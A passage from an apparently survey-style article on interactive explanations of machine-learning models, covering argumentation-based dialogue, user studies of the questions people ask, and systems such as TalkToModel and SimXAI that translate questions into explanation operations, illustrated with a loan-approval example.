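Suppose she gives it 0.2 and replies. Her strongest unused argument, at 0.6, attacks the machine's objection, but it only cancels the backing that the machine has just given that objection. The machine's rating rises to 0.42, still against the claim. She also has a weaker argument, at 0.5, that supports another point in the claim's favour. Because of its position in the graph, this argument raises the machine's rating to 0.546, which is in favour of the claim.

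Rago and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations for each set-up, using random graphs and a simulated human biased against the machine's arguments. The last two columns below split their resolution rate by who gave way.

| Machine's behaviour | Strength it gives the human's arguments | Disagreements resolved | Human changed sides | Machine changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up to four reasons at once, no replies | – | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
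| Argues in turns, up to four arguments | 0 | 11.9% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Argues in turns, no limit | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Argues in turns, no limit | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| Argues in turns, no limit | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |

(The machine can change sides even in the rows marked 0, because an argument that starts at zero can gain strength from its supporters.)

Interaction resolved far more disagreements than the one-off explanation, but mostly because the machine changed sides. The human changed sides in 8.6% of cases with the one-off explanation and in 9.4% with a dialogue limited to the same number of arguments. This rose to 14.9% when the machine could present more arguments. The simulation had no right answer, so it can't show whether the side that changed was wrong. A machine that accepts every argument it receives will agree with a loan officer whether the officer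 is mistaken or well informed.

The exchanges have useful guarantees. If both sides use DF-QuAD and one comes to rate the claim higher, the final shared graph contains at least one argument in the claim's favour, so an observer can see a possible reason for the change. The final positions also do not depend on who contributed each argument or in what order. This makes the system predictable, but it probably does not describe people well, since Dodd and Bradshaw's experiment showed that they take account of who is speaking.

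### Language models that build the graph

All of this assumes that someone has written down the arguments. Freedman and colleagues instead had large language models write them. Their method, ArgLLM, gives the model a claim and has it produce one argument for the claim and one against. In a deeper version, the model also produces an argument for and against each of those, which makes seven nodes including the claim. In separate prompts, the model rates how convincing each argument is, from 0% to 100%. DF-QuAD then computes the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if that strength is above 0.5.

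They tested seven main models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. One set covered common misconceptions, another questions that need several steps of reasoning, and the third medical exam questions. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of 2024, with the two-argument version of ArgLLM:

| Claims | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Asked for its confidence | ArgLLM, model rates the claim too | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 |
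|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 78% | 79% | 79% | 81% | 74% |
| Multi-step | 77% | 75% | 74% | 74% | 66% |
| Medical | 74% | 72% | 71% | 71% | 62% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs match step-by-step prompting while also providing an explanation. This holds when the model also rates the claim itself, but that version is almost exactly as accurate as using the model's confidence in the claim alone. When the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments determine the result, accuracy drops by seven to nine percentage points. Much of the system's accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial rating of the claim, for which the user gets no reasons. The larger GPT-4o showed the same pattern on the medical claims, with 83% accuracy when it rated the claim and 74% when it did not.

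The advantage of the graph is that a user can contest it. In one example, the model Mixtral wrongly judged a claim false because it had given a fallacious counterargument a strength of 0.9. When a user cut that to 0.5, the answer changed to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that DF-QuAD gives users a guarantee they lack when disputing a language model's answer in an ordinary chat: strengthening or adding an argument for the claim cannot lower the claim's strength, and strengthening or adding one against it cannot raise it.

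The paper also says that contestation measurably affects the output, but the proof for DF-QuAD guarantees only the direction of any change, not that a change will occur. Suppose two arguments for refusing the applicant each have strength 1, and she shows that one of them deserves only 0.5. Their combined strength is still 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 1, so her valid objection changes nothing. The quadratic energy rule satisfies a stricter version of the property. Under either rule, the guarantee also covers bad objections, so a user who wrongly marks down a sound argument moves the answer in the direction she wants just as reliably as one who has found a real fallacy.

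Later work has made the method easier to use and reduced the input it needs. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website that displays the graph for yes-or-no questions, lets users contest mistakes in it, and can draw on trusted outside sources. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) compares a newer method, ArgEval, with a version of ArgLLM. With the model gpt-oss-20b, the best-ranking version of ArgEval scored 0.965 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1, against 0.974 for the best ArgLLM version and 0.958 for the model alone. That version of ArgEval used 1.2 million tokens (word fragments) of input, while ArgLLM needed about 80 million. But the eight versions of ArgEval scored from 0.85 to 0.965, so its quality depends a good deal on how designers set it up.

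### From the graph to the model and the user

The proofs are about the graph, but a loan officer wants to know about the model. *Argumentative XAI*, a survey by Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), distinguishes intrinsic explanations from post-hoc ones. An argumentative explanation is intrinsic when the system uses the graph to make its decision. The last step of ArgLLM works this way, so the graph has model faithfulness for that step, meaning that it correctly describes what drives the output. It does not explain why the language model produced those arguments and ratings. A post-hoc graph describes a model that works in some other way, so its faithfulness has to be checked. Rago and colleagues assume that a suitable graph exists.

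The loan formula shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a designer turns the attributions from the static table into arguments for refusal by halving their sizes, which gives income 0.5, debt 0.4 and the missed payment 0.25. DF-QuAD combines these into 0.775, which raises the claim "refuse" from 0.5 to 0.89. So far the graph agrees with the formula. Now the applicant proves that she never missed a payment. The designer removes that argument and adds her clean record as an attack of 0.25. The claim is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.25) = 0.725, still a refusal, but the formula gives her a score of 0.7, an approval. DF-QuAD has handled her challenge in line with the properties proved for it, yet the graph misrepresents the model's decision. A what-if query would have revealed the error, which is a good reason to check a post-hoc graph by running the model on the changed case.

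The strengths are just as uncertain. In the earlier example, the applicant's objection about her income had a strength of 0.5, which was enough to reverse the refusal. A strength of 0.3 would have left the claim at 0.51 and the refusal in place, and nobody could say with confidence which number was right. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that rating an argument is quite subjective, and they found that accuracy varied widely with the wording of the prompts. A precise calculation from such numbers may look more authoritative than it should.

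There is very little evidence about what people do with these systems. Castagna et al. and Freedman et al. leave user studies to future work, and Rago et al. simulate the humans in their exchanges. In *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence*, Stepin, Budzynska et al. (2023) tried a protocol with real users in an exploratory study, and many users asked for alternative explanations. This suggests that the first explanation often did not satisfy them, but it does not show whether they then judged the classifier's output any better.

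It is also unclear how often users would argue with a machine. In the transcripts that Madumal and colleagues coded, argument was common when people explained things to each other, except in question-and-answer sessions, but rare in the 85 dialogues between a person and a chatbot. People may have seen little point in arguing with the chatbots of the time. In the board game, where players could check the assistant's predictions against what they saw, at least one player told the assistant it was wrong.

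## What people ask, say and do when they can question a model

A dialogue protocol specifies which moves a user may make, but not which ones people will choose. To find out, researchers have interviewed people who build or use AI products, logged chatbot conversations and watched data scientists work with explanation tools.

### The questions people bring

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a catalogue of users' questions, the XAI question bank. They started from the technology rather than from users. After listing the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce, they matched each kind to the questions it could answer, and then added questions about the model's training data, output and performance. This gave them nine categories. Here is a loan officer's version of each, with the answer for the refused applicant:

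| Category | Loan question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the model weigh the inputs in general? | Income 0.1, debt −0.2, missed payments −1.0 |
| Why | Why did it refuse her? | Compared with the average applicant, she loses 1.0 for income, 0.8 for debt and 0.5 for the missed payment |
| Why not | Why did it not approve her, when it approved a man with the same income and debt? | He has no missed payments |
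| What if | What if her debt were 12? | A score of 0.1, so an approval |
| How to be that | How much less debt would get her approved? | 1.5 less |
| How to still be this | How much could she earn and still be refused? | Anything below 33 |
| Input | Which past applicants did the bank train the model on? | Needs the bank's data records |
| Output | What should I do with a score of −0.3? | Depends on the bank's rules for overriding the model |
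| Performance | How often is the model wrong about people like her? | Needs records of who repaid |

The loan formula is enough to answer the first six questions, but the last three require other information. The performance question is the most directly relevant to discrimination, because an officer who knew where the model tends to go wrong would know which refusals to check.

Liao and colleagues then asked 20 user-experience and design practitioners at IBM what their users wanted to know. Nearly all of the practitioners worked on different products. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the nine categories. Some of the others added new forms to the bank, including requests to define a term, follow-ups about why the model uses a certain input, and questions about how the system changes over time.

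Why-questions came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. This fits the conversational account, which predicts that people question a model mainly when something looks wrong. Questions about performance repeatedly ranked lowest, especially for users without a background in AI. The designers thought accuracy figures were hard for lay people to interpret, might not match what users experienced, and would rarely change how anyone used the system. The ranking may therefore reflect the designers' doubts about the available answers as much as users' lack of interest.

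All of this comes second-hand from designers speaking for their users. A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), recommends asking users directly what questions they have, why they have them, and what a good answer would look like. It describes doing this with nine doctors and research nurses for a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

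Kuźba and Biecek (2020), in *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, recorded what people chose to type to a chatbot about a model that predicts whether a passenger would have survived the sinking of the Titanic. The chatbot could give a prediction, show how much each input contributed to it and plot how it would change with one input, but people could ask anything. Over two weeks, Kuźba and Biecek collected 621 conversations of at least three queries each, mostly with people from data science communities.

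Users asked why-questions in 73 conversations and what-if questions in 72. They asked "what do you know about me", the only query that the chatbot suggested with a button, in 57. They asked about the dataset in 54, about which inputs matter in 31 and about how to improve their chances in 24. Only 14 conversations included a question about the model itself, and its accuracy or confidence came up only a few times. The questions that would best help a person decide when to doubt a model were therefore rare here too, even though these users could probably have understood the answers.

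The most common type occurred in only 12% of conversations. The counts for all the types add up to 368, so at least 253 conversations, or 41%, contained none of them. People presumably spent many of those conversations entering passenger details and reading the predictions.

What-if questions were far rarer in the IBM interviews, where the designers mentioned only three user questions about changing a case. The difference probably comes from what people knew they could ask. Few commercial products offered what-if queries at the time, whereas the chatbot answered them immediately, and some of its users may have seen a demonstration. How often people ask a question therefore depends partly on what the system offers, so designers may be wrong to drop a feature because nobody asks for it.

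According to Hilton's theory, every why-question contains a contrast, but only one conversation included an explicit question about why two predictions differed. Users compared cases indirectly, by asking "what about Jack?" or asking for predictions for several passengers in turn. This supports Hilton's view that the contrast usually goes unspoken, so designers can't rely on users to state it.

People without technical training have more basic questions. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), where lay participants discussed explanations of image classifications with a chatbot, 87 of their questions were about general concepts, such as "What is a deep learning model?". Other questions were about whether the explanation method itself could go wrong. A loan officer who doesn't know what an attribution is can't use one to judge a loan refusal, so an explanation system for such users may first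 have to teach them the basic concepts.

### What practitioners say they want

For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people who already used explanation methods such as SHAP at work. Fourteen were doctors who also did research, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. When asked what would make explanations comfortable to use every day, 24 brought up dialogue without prompting, and 25 wanted it in the end. They were frustrated that they could not follow up on an explanation or ask their own questions about it.

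The preference is strong, but it is largely for a system the interviewees imagined rather than one they had tried. Some of what they wanted doesn't require dialogue. Twenty-four wanted to stop having to learn and write commands, and a dashboard with buttons would also solve that problem. When the interviewers asked about preferences directly, they offered only a single explanation or a dialogue, not a dashboard or a what-if screen.

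People who try several forms of explanation may want all of them. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), ten machine-learning practitioners used a tool that presented explanations in different ways. The researchers wanted to learn which way participants preferred, but participants often used all of them and asked to be able to switch. Most managed to answer questions with the tool, though they struggled with background concepts such as how common each outcome is before one looks at the case.

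In interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 24 of 26 practitioners also wanted to know how accurate the explanations were. "I constantly struggle with worrying about using an incorrect explanation," one said. Dialogue alone would not relieve this worry, because the answers would come from the same attribution methods.

Liao and colleagues found that product teams often worried about users trusting a system too little, and saw explanations as a way to increase adoption. A team with that aim could easily count a rise in acceptance as success, even if users were accepting more bad advice.

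### What people do with explanations

Data scientists should be among the users best equipped to notice a faulty model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Five could use SHAP to examine it. The other six had a generalised additive model, which people can inspect directly because it adds up a separate curve for each input. The researchers had built six common problems into the task, based on earlier interviews with data scientists.

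To create one problem, the researchers replaced the true age of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. This made the predictions spike at 38. Four of the 11 participants noticed that something was wrong. One participant said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence and was not sure why, but concluded that it made sense.

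Another participant ran further tests on the data, found that the results matched SHAP's for age, and reported complete confidence. The match gave little reason for confidence, because the tests and SHAP used the same altered data. Follow-up questions to a model have the same weakness, because the answers depend on the bank's records, including any mistakes in them.

On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available.

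Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, who saw charts from the same tools but could not explore the model. About half saw charts with labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for deployment as the others did and were no more likely to voice suspicions. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants gave deployment ratings above the midpoint. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 55% did not understand it at all.

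People who had used machine learning for longer, and those who read the charts more accurately, were more cautious and gave lower deployment ratings. People's confidence in their understanding was a somewhat useful signal, since it correlated at 0.49 with how accurately they read the charts.

These results show that people can trust a model too much even when they have explanations. Whether the explanations caused this is unknown, because no group judged the model without a tool. Kaur and colleagues also did not compare static with interactive explanations, but they suggest that back-and-forth communication might help. One participant, who had grown sceptical of SHAP, wanted a tool that could follow up on an evaluation, but found it hard to evaluate anything without a hypothesis. Interaction may therefore help most when a user already has a hypothesis to test.

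*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023) reviews 48 studies that tested interactive explanations with users. It sorts the techniques into three groups, which roughly let people choose what to see, change something, or hold a dialogue. According to Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, the most common techniques in that review were clarifying, where users open more detail on demand, and simulating, which is close to a what-if query. The review's findings may therefore apply more to menus and adjustable inputs than to conversation.

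Studies in the review repeatedly found that interactive explanations increased perceived usefulness and improved the joint performance of the person and the AI, but took more time. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted, and the review describes the evidence for benefits as unclear. Joint performance could have improved because people judged the advice better or because they simply followed a mostly correct AI more often, and the conflicting results on overconfidence don't rule out either explanation.

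Evidence about dialogue in particular is thinner. Mindlin and colleagues analysed 15 systems, most of which dealt with toy problems, and found key limitations in how researchers evaluate such systems. Their review appeared in 2025, but its literature search dates from February 2023, so it omits later systems built on large language models.

### Questioning models at work

Very little published work, even from 2025 and 2026, covers people questioning models in their everyday jobs. No bank, hospital or public agency seems to have published logs that connect what its staff asked a model with the decisions they then made, and teams that develop models seem to have published hardly more. Cappuccio and colleagues likewise describe a gap between the explanation algorithms researchers design and their use in real settings.

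The IBM interviews provide older, indirect evidence. About two thirds of the products described their data or algorithm to users, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions. A designer who worked on a medical imaging system said that doctors cared most about keeping their workflow intact, and that every added explanation disrupted it. In supply-chain management, by contrast, users needed to know why the system predicted a late delivery, because the reason determined what they did next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. An explanation can therefore be useful even to someone who never doubts the prediction.

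If a bank published its logs, they would be good evidence of which questions officers ask, how often and at what point in a case, but much weaker evidence of whether asking helps. Suppose an officer questions the model about 20 difficult applications and decides 12 of them correctly, and decides 72 of 80 easy ones correctly without asking anything. Her accuracy is 60% when she asks questions and 90% when she doesn't, which makes questioning look harmful. But if she would have got only 10 of the difficult cases right without asking, the questions helped her decide two more correctly.

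The log can't show what she would have decided without asking. To find out, the bank would have to withhold the explanations in a random selection of cases and compare her decisions with and without them. Even then, the bank could check only some of her decisions, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

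## Turning a user's question into an explanation operation

Attribution methods and counterfactual searches don't accept questions in ordinary language, so a conversational system has to translate each user's question into an explanation operation. This is a function the system can run to get an answer, such as computing an attribution or predicting the outcome for an edited case. Translation mistakes are easy to miss because the system usually still runs an operation and replies.

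### Two questions, step by step

Suppose the refused applicant is number 207 in the bank's records. The loan officer has her file open and types "Why was she refused?", then "And if her debt were 12?". The system handles each question in five steps.

| Step | "Why was she refused?" | "And if her debt were 12?" |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question | A request for reasons | A question about a changed case |
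| Choose an operation | Feature attribution | What-if query |
| Fill its arguments | Applicant 207, from the open file | Applicant 207, from the previous turn; debt; 12 |
| Run it on the model | Income −1.0, debt −0.8, missed payment −0.5 | 3.0 − 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Word the answer | Compared with the average applicant, her income counted most against her, then her debt, then the missed payment | With a debt of 12 she would score 0.1, and the bank would lend |

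Neither question names the applicant. For the first, the system can use the applicant whose file is open. It stores that applicant's number and looks it up when "her" appears in the second question. The second question also doesn't say what the officer wants to know, so the system has to infer that a changed input calls for a new prediction. It must also treat 12 as the new debt. If it subtracted 12 from the old debt instead, the applicant would owe 2 and score 2.1.

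If the officer's third question is "What about an income of 32?", it is unclear whether the debt stays at 12 or returns to 14. With a debt of 12 the applicant scores 0.3 and gets the loan, but with a debt of 14 she scores −0.1 and doesn't. Both readings are reasonable, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them or has to ask the officer.

### From three requests to a query language

*Glass-Box* (Sokol and Flach, 2018), an early version of this pipeline, ran on a do-it-yourself smart speaker. Users played one of ten loan applicants and questioned a decision tree trained on German credit records, by voice or text. They could request the shortest counterfactual, a counterfactual that left a chosen input unchanged, or a list of all the changes that would reverse the decision. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a series of conditions, so the system searched for a route to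 the opposite decision that differed in as few conditions as possible. A refused applicant might be told that cutting her debt by 1.5 would get her the loan. If she objected that she couldn't, she might then be told that earning 3 more would also work. Sokol and Flach believed their prototype was the first to explain a model's predictions through dialogue. They planned a user study but had no results to report.

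TalkToModel could answer many more kinds of question, about any classifier for tabular data. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes its query language, which has about two dozen operations for selecting groups of people, changing inputs, making predictions, ranking inputs by importance, finding counterfactuals and summarising the model's errors. For example, TalkToModel translates a question about the three most important inputs for people older than thirty-five into `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`.

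The officer's first question would become a filter for applicant 207 followed by an explanation. Her second would start with an operation called "previous filter", which retrieves the last selection. If that selection was itself a "previous filter", the system keeps going back through earlier selections until it reaches the filter for applicant 207. A similar operation retrieves the user's last request, so the officer can follow up with "and for applicant 208?".

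A language model translates each question into a query, and a grammar limits what it can write. TalkToModel adapts this grammar to each dataset, so for the loan model a query could mention only income, debt and missed payments as inputs. As the language model writes the query, the system assigns zero probability to any continuation that would break the grammar. The query is therefore always valid, but it may not be the one the user meant.

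Training the language model requires many questions paired with their queries, which a bank with a new model would not have. Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates, such as "Explain the predictions on data with {NUMERIC_FEATURE} greater than {NUMERIC_VALUE}". The system fills the gaps with a dataset's own input names and values, typically producing 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. A new dataset therefore needs no hand-labelling, but the model learns only from questions its designers thought to include.

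### Which explanation to run

"Why was she refused?" calls for an attribution, but attribution methods can disagree. Unless the user requests a particular method, TalkToModel computes attributions with SHAP and four settings of LIME, then chooses among them. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near the case.

To compare explanations, the system adds small random noise to the input that each explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes on average. It repeats this for the top two inputs, the top three and so on, up to half of all the inputs, and adds up the changes. It chooses the explanation with the largest total, because disturbing the inputs that matter most should change the prediction most. If the totals are within 0.01 of each other, it chooses the explanation that is more stable under small changes to the case.

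The loan model has three inputs, so only the top one counts. The same amount of noise changes the score ten times as much through missed payments as through income, because their weights are 1.0 and 0.1. An explanation that ranked missed payments first would therefore beat the static table, which ranks income first. (Putting the inputs on a common scale beforehand could change this result.)

Both rankings are correct. The table compares the applicant with an average applicant, whereas the noise test measures how much her score changes when her own figures change slightly. The system chooses between them automatically, which spares the officer a technical decision but also determines which comparison the officer sees. Hilton's theory suggests that this choice should depend on the contrast the officer has in mind.

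Slack and colleagues found that the chosen explanations beat SHAP and every LIME setting in five of six comparisons. But their measures also track how predictions change when inputs are perturbed, which favored explanations chosen on almost the same basis.

### How well TalkToModel worked

Slack and colleagues tested the translation on three datasets, and counted a query as correct only if it matched the right one exactly, arguments included. These are the results for their best model, a version of Google's T5:

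| Dataset | Test questions | Query structure seen in training | New query structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 201 | 74.6% | 44.6% | 63.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 146 | 76.9% | 24.1% | 66.4% |
| Diabetes | 190 | 84.4% | 51.2% | 76.8% |

The model did much worse on questions that combined operations in ways not found in its training data. The test questions also had limited variety, because the researchers wrote 50 for each dataset and had crowd workers reword them.

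A user study with 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals compared TalkToModel with a popular explanation dashboard. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model with one system and five similar questions with the other. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction. Participants could also respond that they could not determine the answer.

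| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | ML professionals, dashboard | ML professionals, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Correct, of all questions | about 49% | about 79% | about 46% | about 94% |

The last row is the product of the first two, so unanswered questions count as wrong. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 with the dashboard.

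73% of the healthcare workers said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. The paper's other headline figure is that 85% of the machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. Only 54% of the professionals, or seven people, said they would be more likely to use it, even though they correctly answered every question they attempted with it. One wrote, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

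The accuracy gain is large, but the task favored a text box. Participants could type a survey question almost word for word, whereas with the dashboard they had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs. Nearly half of the dashboard mistakes came from two questions about which inputs mattered most for one patient. The study shows that people can find a figure faster and more reliably by asking for it, but it did not test whether they could judge a prediction.

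### Other ways to match questions

TalkToModel was designed for data in tables. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to models that classify text, such as hate speech detectors. The system first identifies the type of question, then separately picks out details such as the case number. If two question types seem equally likely, or a necessary detail is missing, it asks the user. It correctly translated between 79% and 84% of the questions from its user study, which are a more realistic test than reworded questions from the researchers. Even so, Feldhus and colleagues describe the problem as far from solved.

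A correctly translated question can still get a poor answer. InterroLang's counterfactuals were among its lowest-rated responses, with only 27% of helpfulness ratings positive, because its method often failed to find a change that altered the prediction. People preferred free-text explanations, but a separate language model wrote these from the input and the classifier's prediction, so they did not necessarily reflect the classifier's actual reasons.

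In a further study, six people, including four of the paper's authors, tried to guess the classifier's prediction after seeing explanations. They were right in 95% of the cases where they had seen a free-text explanation, the highest rate for any explanation type, possibly because a text written to justify a prediction tends to reveal it. Participants rarely guessed after one explanation, which Feldhus and colleagues take as a sign that single explanations are not enough. However, no group was limited to a single explanation, so the study could not test this.

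*From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022) presents XAgent, a system built at about the same time that matches each question to one of 73 in an extended version of the XAI question bank. The language model GPT-3 generated alternative wordings, and people with a background in machine learning rated how close they were to the originals. XAgent replaces the name of any input with a placeholder, so the same question about debt or income looks identical, and then finds the most likely match. If the match's estimated probability is below 0.5, XAgent asks the user to rephrase. It assumes that users write input names exactly as they appear in the dataset, so it could mishandle a question from an officer who wrote "borrowing" for "debt".

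XAgent answers most of the 73 questions with a fixed method or source of information, and the choice affects the answer. If the officer asks why the model refused applicant 207 but approved the man with the same income and debt, XAgent treats the question as a request for counterfactuals and might reply that she would need to cut her debt by 1.5. That is true, but it does not explain the difference, since he has the same debt. TalkToModel's query for this question compares the two applicants' attributions. Income and debt have the same attributions for both, but missed payments get −0.5 for her and +0.5 for him, so the reply correctly points to the missed payment.

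### Letting a language model call the functions

These systems need templates, rules or specially trained translators, which designers have to extend for each new kind of question. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) acknowledged that XAgent's template answers were inflexible and that the system could not answer questions requiring outside knowledge. More recent systems give the whole conversation to a language model trained to call functions. The designer writes a short description of each function, and the model selects a function and its arguments.

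Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *SimXAI* with an open 8-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. SimXAI has 11 functions, based mostly on the question bank. One returns a prediction from the model being explained. Others explain why the model made that prediction, why it did not make another, what would change the prediction and what would leave it the same. The rest cover what-if queries and the model's overall behaviour, performance, data, design and outputs.

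SimXAI first decides whether a question needs a function. If it does, the language model chooses one and takes the arguments from the question. If an argument is missing, the system searches the earlier conversation, and it asks the user only if it finds nothing there. It repeats this until the function call is complete, then runs the function and puts the result into words. If the officer's first question were "And if the debt were 12?", SimXAI should ask which applicant she means. If she had already discussed two applicants, it might pick the wrong one without asking.

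| Test | Questions | Right function chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long dialogues, sentiment analysis | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long dialogues, heart rate | 31 | 96% |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that context helps the model, because it scored higher on long dialogues, but the samples are too small to confirm this. With 40 questions, a score of 92.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 97%. The long dialogues may also be easier because GPT-5.1 wrote them, in some cases with the 11 function descriptions in its prompt. Five members of the research group rated the dialogues' realism at 3.75 out of 5 on average.

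The figures are also not comparable with TalkToModel's, because they measure only whether the system chose the right function. A what-if query about the wrong applicant would still count as correct. In a separate check, 91% to 95% of the answers that depended on earlier turns used that context coherently.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured narration faithfulness, which is whether the wording correctly reports what the function returned. SimXAI's answers were faithful in 93.6% of cases for sentiment analysis and 91.5% for heart rate. Template-based systems are less prone to such errors because they copy the results into prepared sentences. If errors in choosing the function and wording the answer are independent, the sentiment figures give about an 87% chance that both steps are right for one question and about a 49% chance that both are right for five questions in a row.

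### Replacing only the conversation

The strongest evidence for tool calling comes from an experiment in which Nguyen and colleagues replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer with SimXAI. They kept the data, classifier and explanation methods the same, so any difference had to come from how the system handled the conversation. Thirty lay people used both versions, in random order, to answer multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model.

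| | Original TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, of questions answered | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns of conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Turns per correct answer | 2.70 | 1.32 |

Eighty percent of participants preferred the version with SimXAI. Participants gave 100 wrong answers with the original version and 19 with SimXAI. This accounts for almost all of the difference between the versions, since participants declared a question unanswerable 24 times with each. When the original layer misinterpreted a question, people often seem to have accepted the reply, and they still rated the accuracy of its responses at 3.63 out of 5.

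The original version's 59.0% is surprisingly low, since healthcare workers scored 91.8% with TalkToModel in the earlier study. The questions probably explain much of the gap. In the earlier study, each question was self-contained and participants first worked through a tutorial. The later study deliberately included follow-ups, such as what the prediction would be if "it" rose to a new value. The participants also differed. In both studies, the winning system's designers chose the questions, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

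### Fluent answers to the wrong question

Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how the original TalkToModel could mislead a user. After asking what would happen if a patient's glucose were 50, the user asked, "What if it was 105?" The system kept the glucose at 50, set the body mass index to 105 and predicted diabetes. With the glucose at 105, the model predicted no diabetes.

The officer could run into the same problem. She asks about a debt of 12, learns that the bank would lend, and then asks, "What if it were 11?" If the system takes "it" to mean income, it calculates 1.1 − 2.4 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −1.8, a refusal. The correct score, with debt at 11, is 0.3, an approval. She might conclude that the model lowers applicants' scores for paying off debt and stop trusting it, although the error was in interpreting her question. Translation errors can therefore lead people to rely on a model too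 little as well as too much.

TalkToModel's reply in the diabetes example mentioned both settings, so an attentive user could have spotted the mistake. It would be safer to show the interpreted query separately, before the answer, in a form the user can correct. InterroLang asks the user about a missing detail, which gives some protection, but only when the system detects that something is missing.

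Some questions have no suitable operation. *Conversational Explanations* criticises earlier systems for handling only a limited set of predefined queries. Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert found no method that met their criteria for 12 of their 73 questions, including what the system's overall logic is and why it does not use a certain input. Slack and colleagues, by contrast, report that TalkToModel's grammar covers 30 of 31 core questions from the question bank. But they count the question about overall logic as covered because the system can list important inputs and their interactions, which may not be what the user wanted to know.

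The systems also differ in how they respond when no available operation suits the question. XAgent can ask the user to rephrase. TalkToModel's translator can only write valid queries, so it may produce one even for a question outside its grammar. SimXAI can answer from the language model's general knowledge, which is fine for defining a term. Doing so is riskier when the officer asks whether one missed payment is a serious warning sign, because the reply may look just like one based on the bank's model.

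Letting the user try again is not a reliable remedy. Nguyen and colleagues report that the designers of ECHO, another tool-calling system, suggest the language model can retry until the answer is satisfactory. But an officer who already believes the applicant is a bad risk may be satisfied too soon.

### From understood questions to better decisions

A system influences which questions people ask, even when it understands all of them. In the loan study by He and colleagues, people using two rule-based chatbots opened partial dependence plots an average of about 14 times each, compared with 3.6 times for people using a language-model agent. The rule-based chatbots always listed their options in the same order, which He and colleagues suspect affected what people chose.

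Designers can also steer users deliberately. Wijekoon, Corsar and colleagues (*Tell me more*, 2024) built a loan chatbot that offers follow-ups to complete, replace or check an explanation, for example by running a second attribution method. In a study with 54 people, those who could follow up gave more positive ratings and spent an average of 18 minutes, compared with 13 for those who could not. Checking one method against another could expose an unreliable explanation, but the study measured satisfaction and engagement, not whether people made better decisions.

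Accurate translation shows that a system has understood the question, but not that its answer helps anyone decide when to follow the model. In the TalkToModel study, healthcare workers became more willing to trust the interface over five questions, none of which asked them to judge whether a prediction was right. Slack and colleagues themselves warn that making models easier to understand could give people a false sense of trust.

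TalkToModel has an operation that could help with that judgement. It trains a small decision tree on the model's past errors and reports the conditions under which the model tends to fail. In one example, it describes a group of 53 patients for whom the model was wrong 62% of the time. The same reply describes another group for whom the model was wrong 100% of the time, but that group has only two patients, so a loan officer with a similar report would need to check the size of each group. The user study asked participants to count the model's errors of one kind, but not to use such patterns to decide which predictions to doubt.

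## What-if tools and counterfactual exploration by users

In some what-if tools, the user does all the editing. A loan officer, for example, can change an applicant's debt on the screen, so she doesn't need a system to interpret her question. Other tools search for a change that would reverse the prediction, within limits that the user sets.

### Editing an input and watching the output

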